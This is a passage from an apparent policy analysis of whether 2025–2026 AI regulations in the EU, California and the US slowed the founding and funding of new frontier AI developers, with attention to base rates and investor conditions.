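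The number depends on which developers are counted. AMI Labs wants to build models of the physical world, and Ineffable Intelligence wants to build models that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Both are trying to surpass today's language models with a different approach. A count limited to developers of general-purpose language models would include, at most, Humans&.

The older entrants also kept raising money. Between September 2025 and October 2026, Mistral, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek raised a total of about $32 billion, if the reported figure for Safe Superintelligence is right. More than 70 per cent of that went to DeepSeek. Mistral's round came a month after the European duties took effect, and Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence came a month after the American government shut down Fable.

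Three new companies in 16 months is roughly the earlier pace. Seven of the entrants described above started in the 31 months from January 2023 to July 2025, a rate that predicts between three and four in 16 months. But these are too few companies to tell whether the rules slowed entry. If the rules had halved the rate, the expected number would be about 1.8, and there would still be about a 27 per cent chance of seeing three or more, assuming that companies start independently of each other. Neither list is a complete census.

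Even a reliable count would be weak evidence of what a licence would do, because the laws in force leave out a licence's most burdensome requirements. A new developer in California can start a run of 10^26 FLOP without showing anyone its security plan. In the EU, no official has to approve the run, so investors don't have to consider the risk that approval takes eighteen months. The American release controls are closer to a licence, but they began only in June 2026, after all three of the new companies had raised their money.

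Investors were also unusually willing to fund AI companies in this period. A founder who could raise $1 billion before having a product could ignore a cost that would have ruined their company when funding was scarce. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If private investors also become more cautious, the number of new developers will probably drop whatever the rules are, and it will be hard to tell how much regulation contributed.
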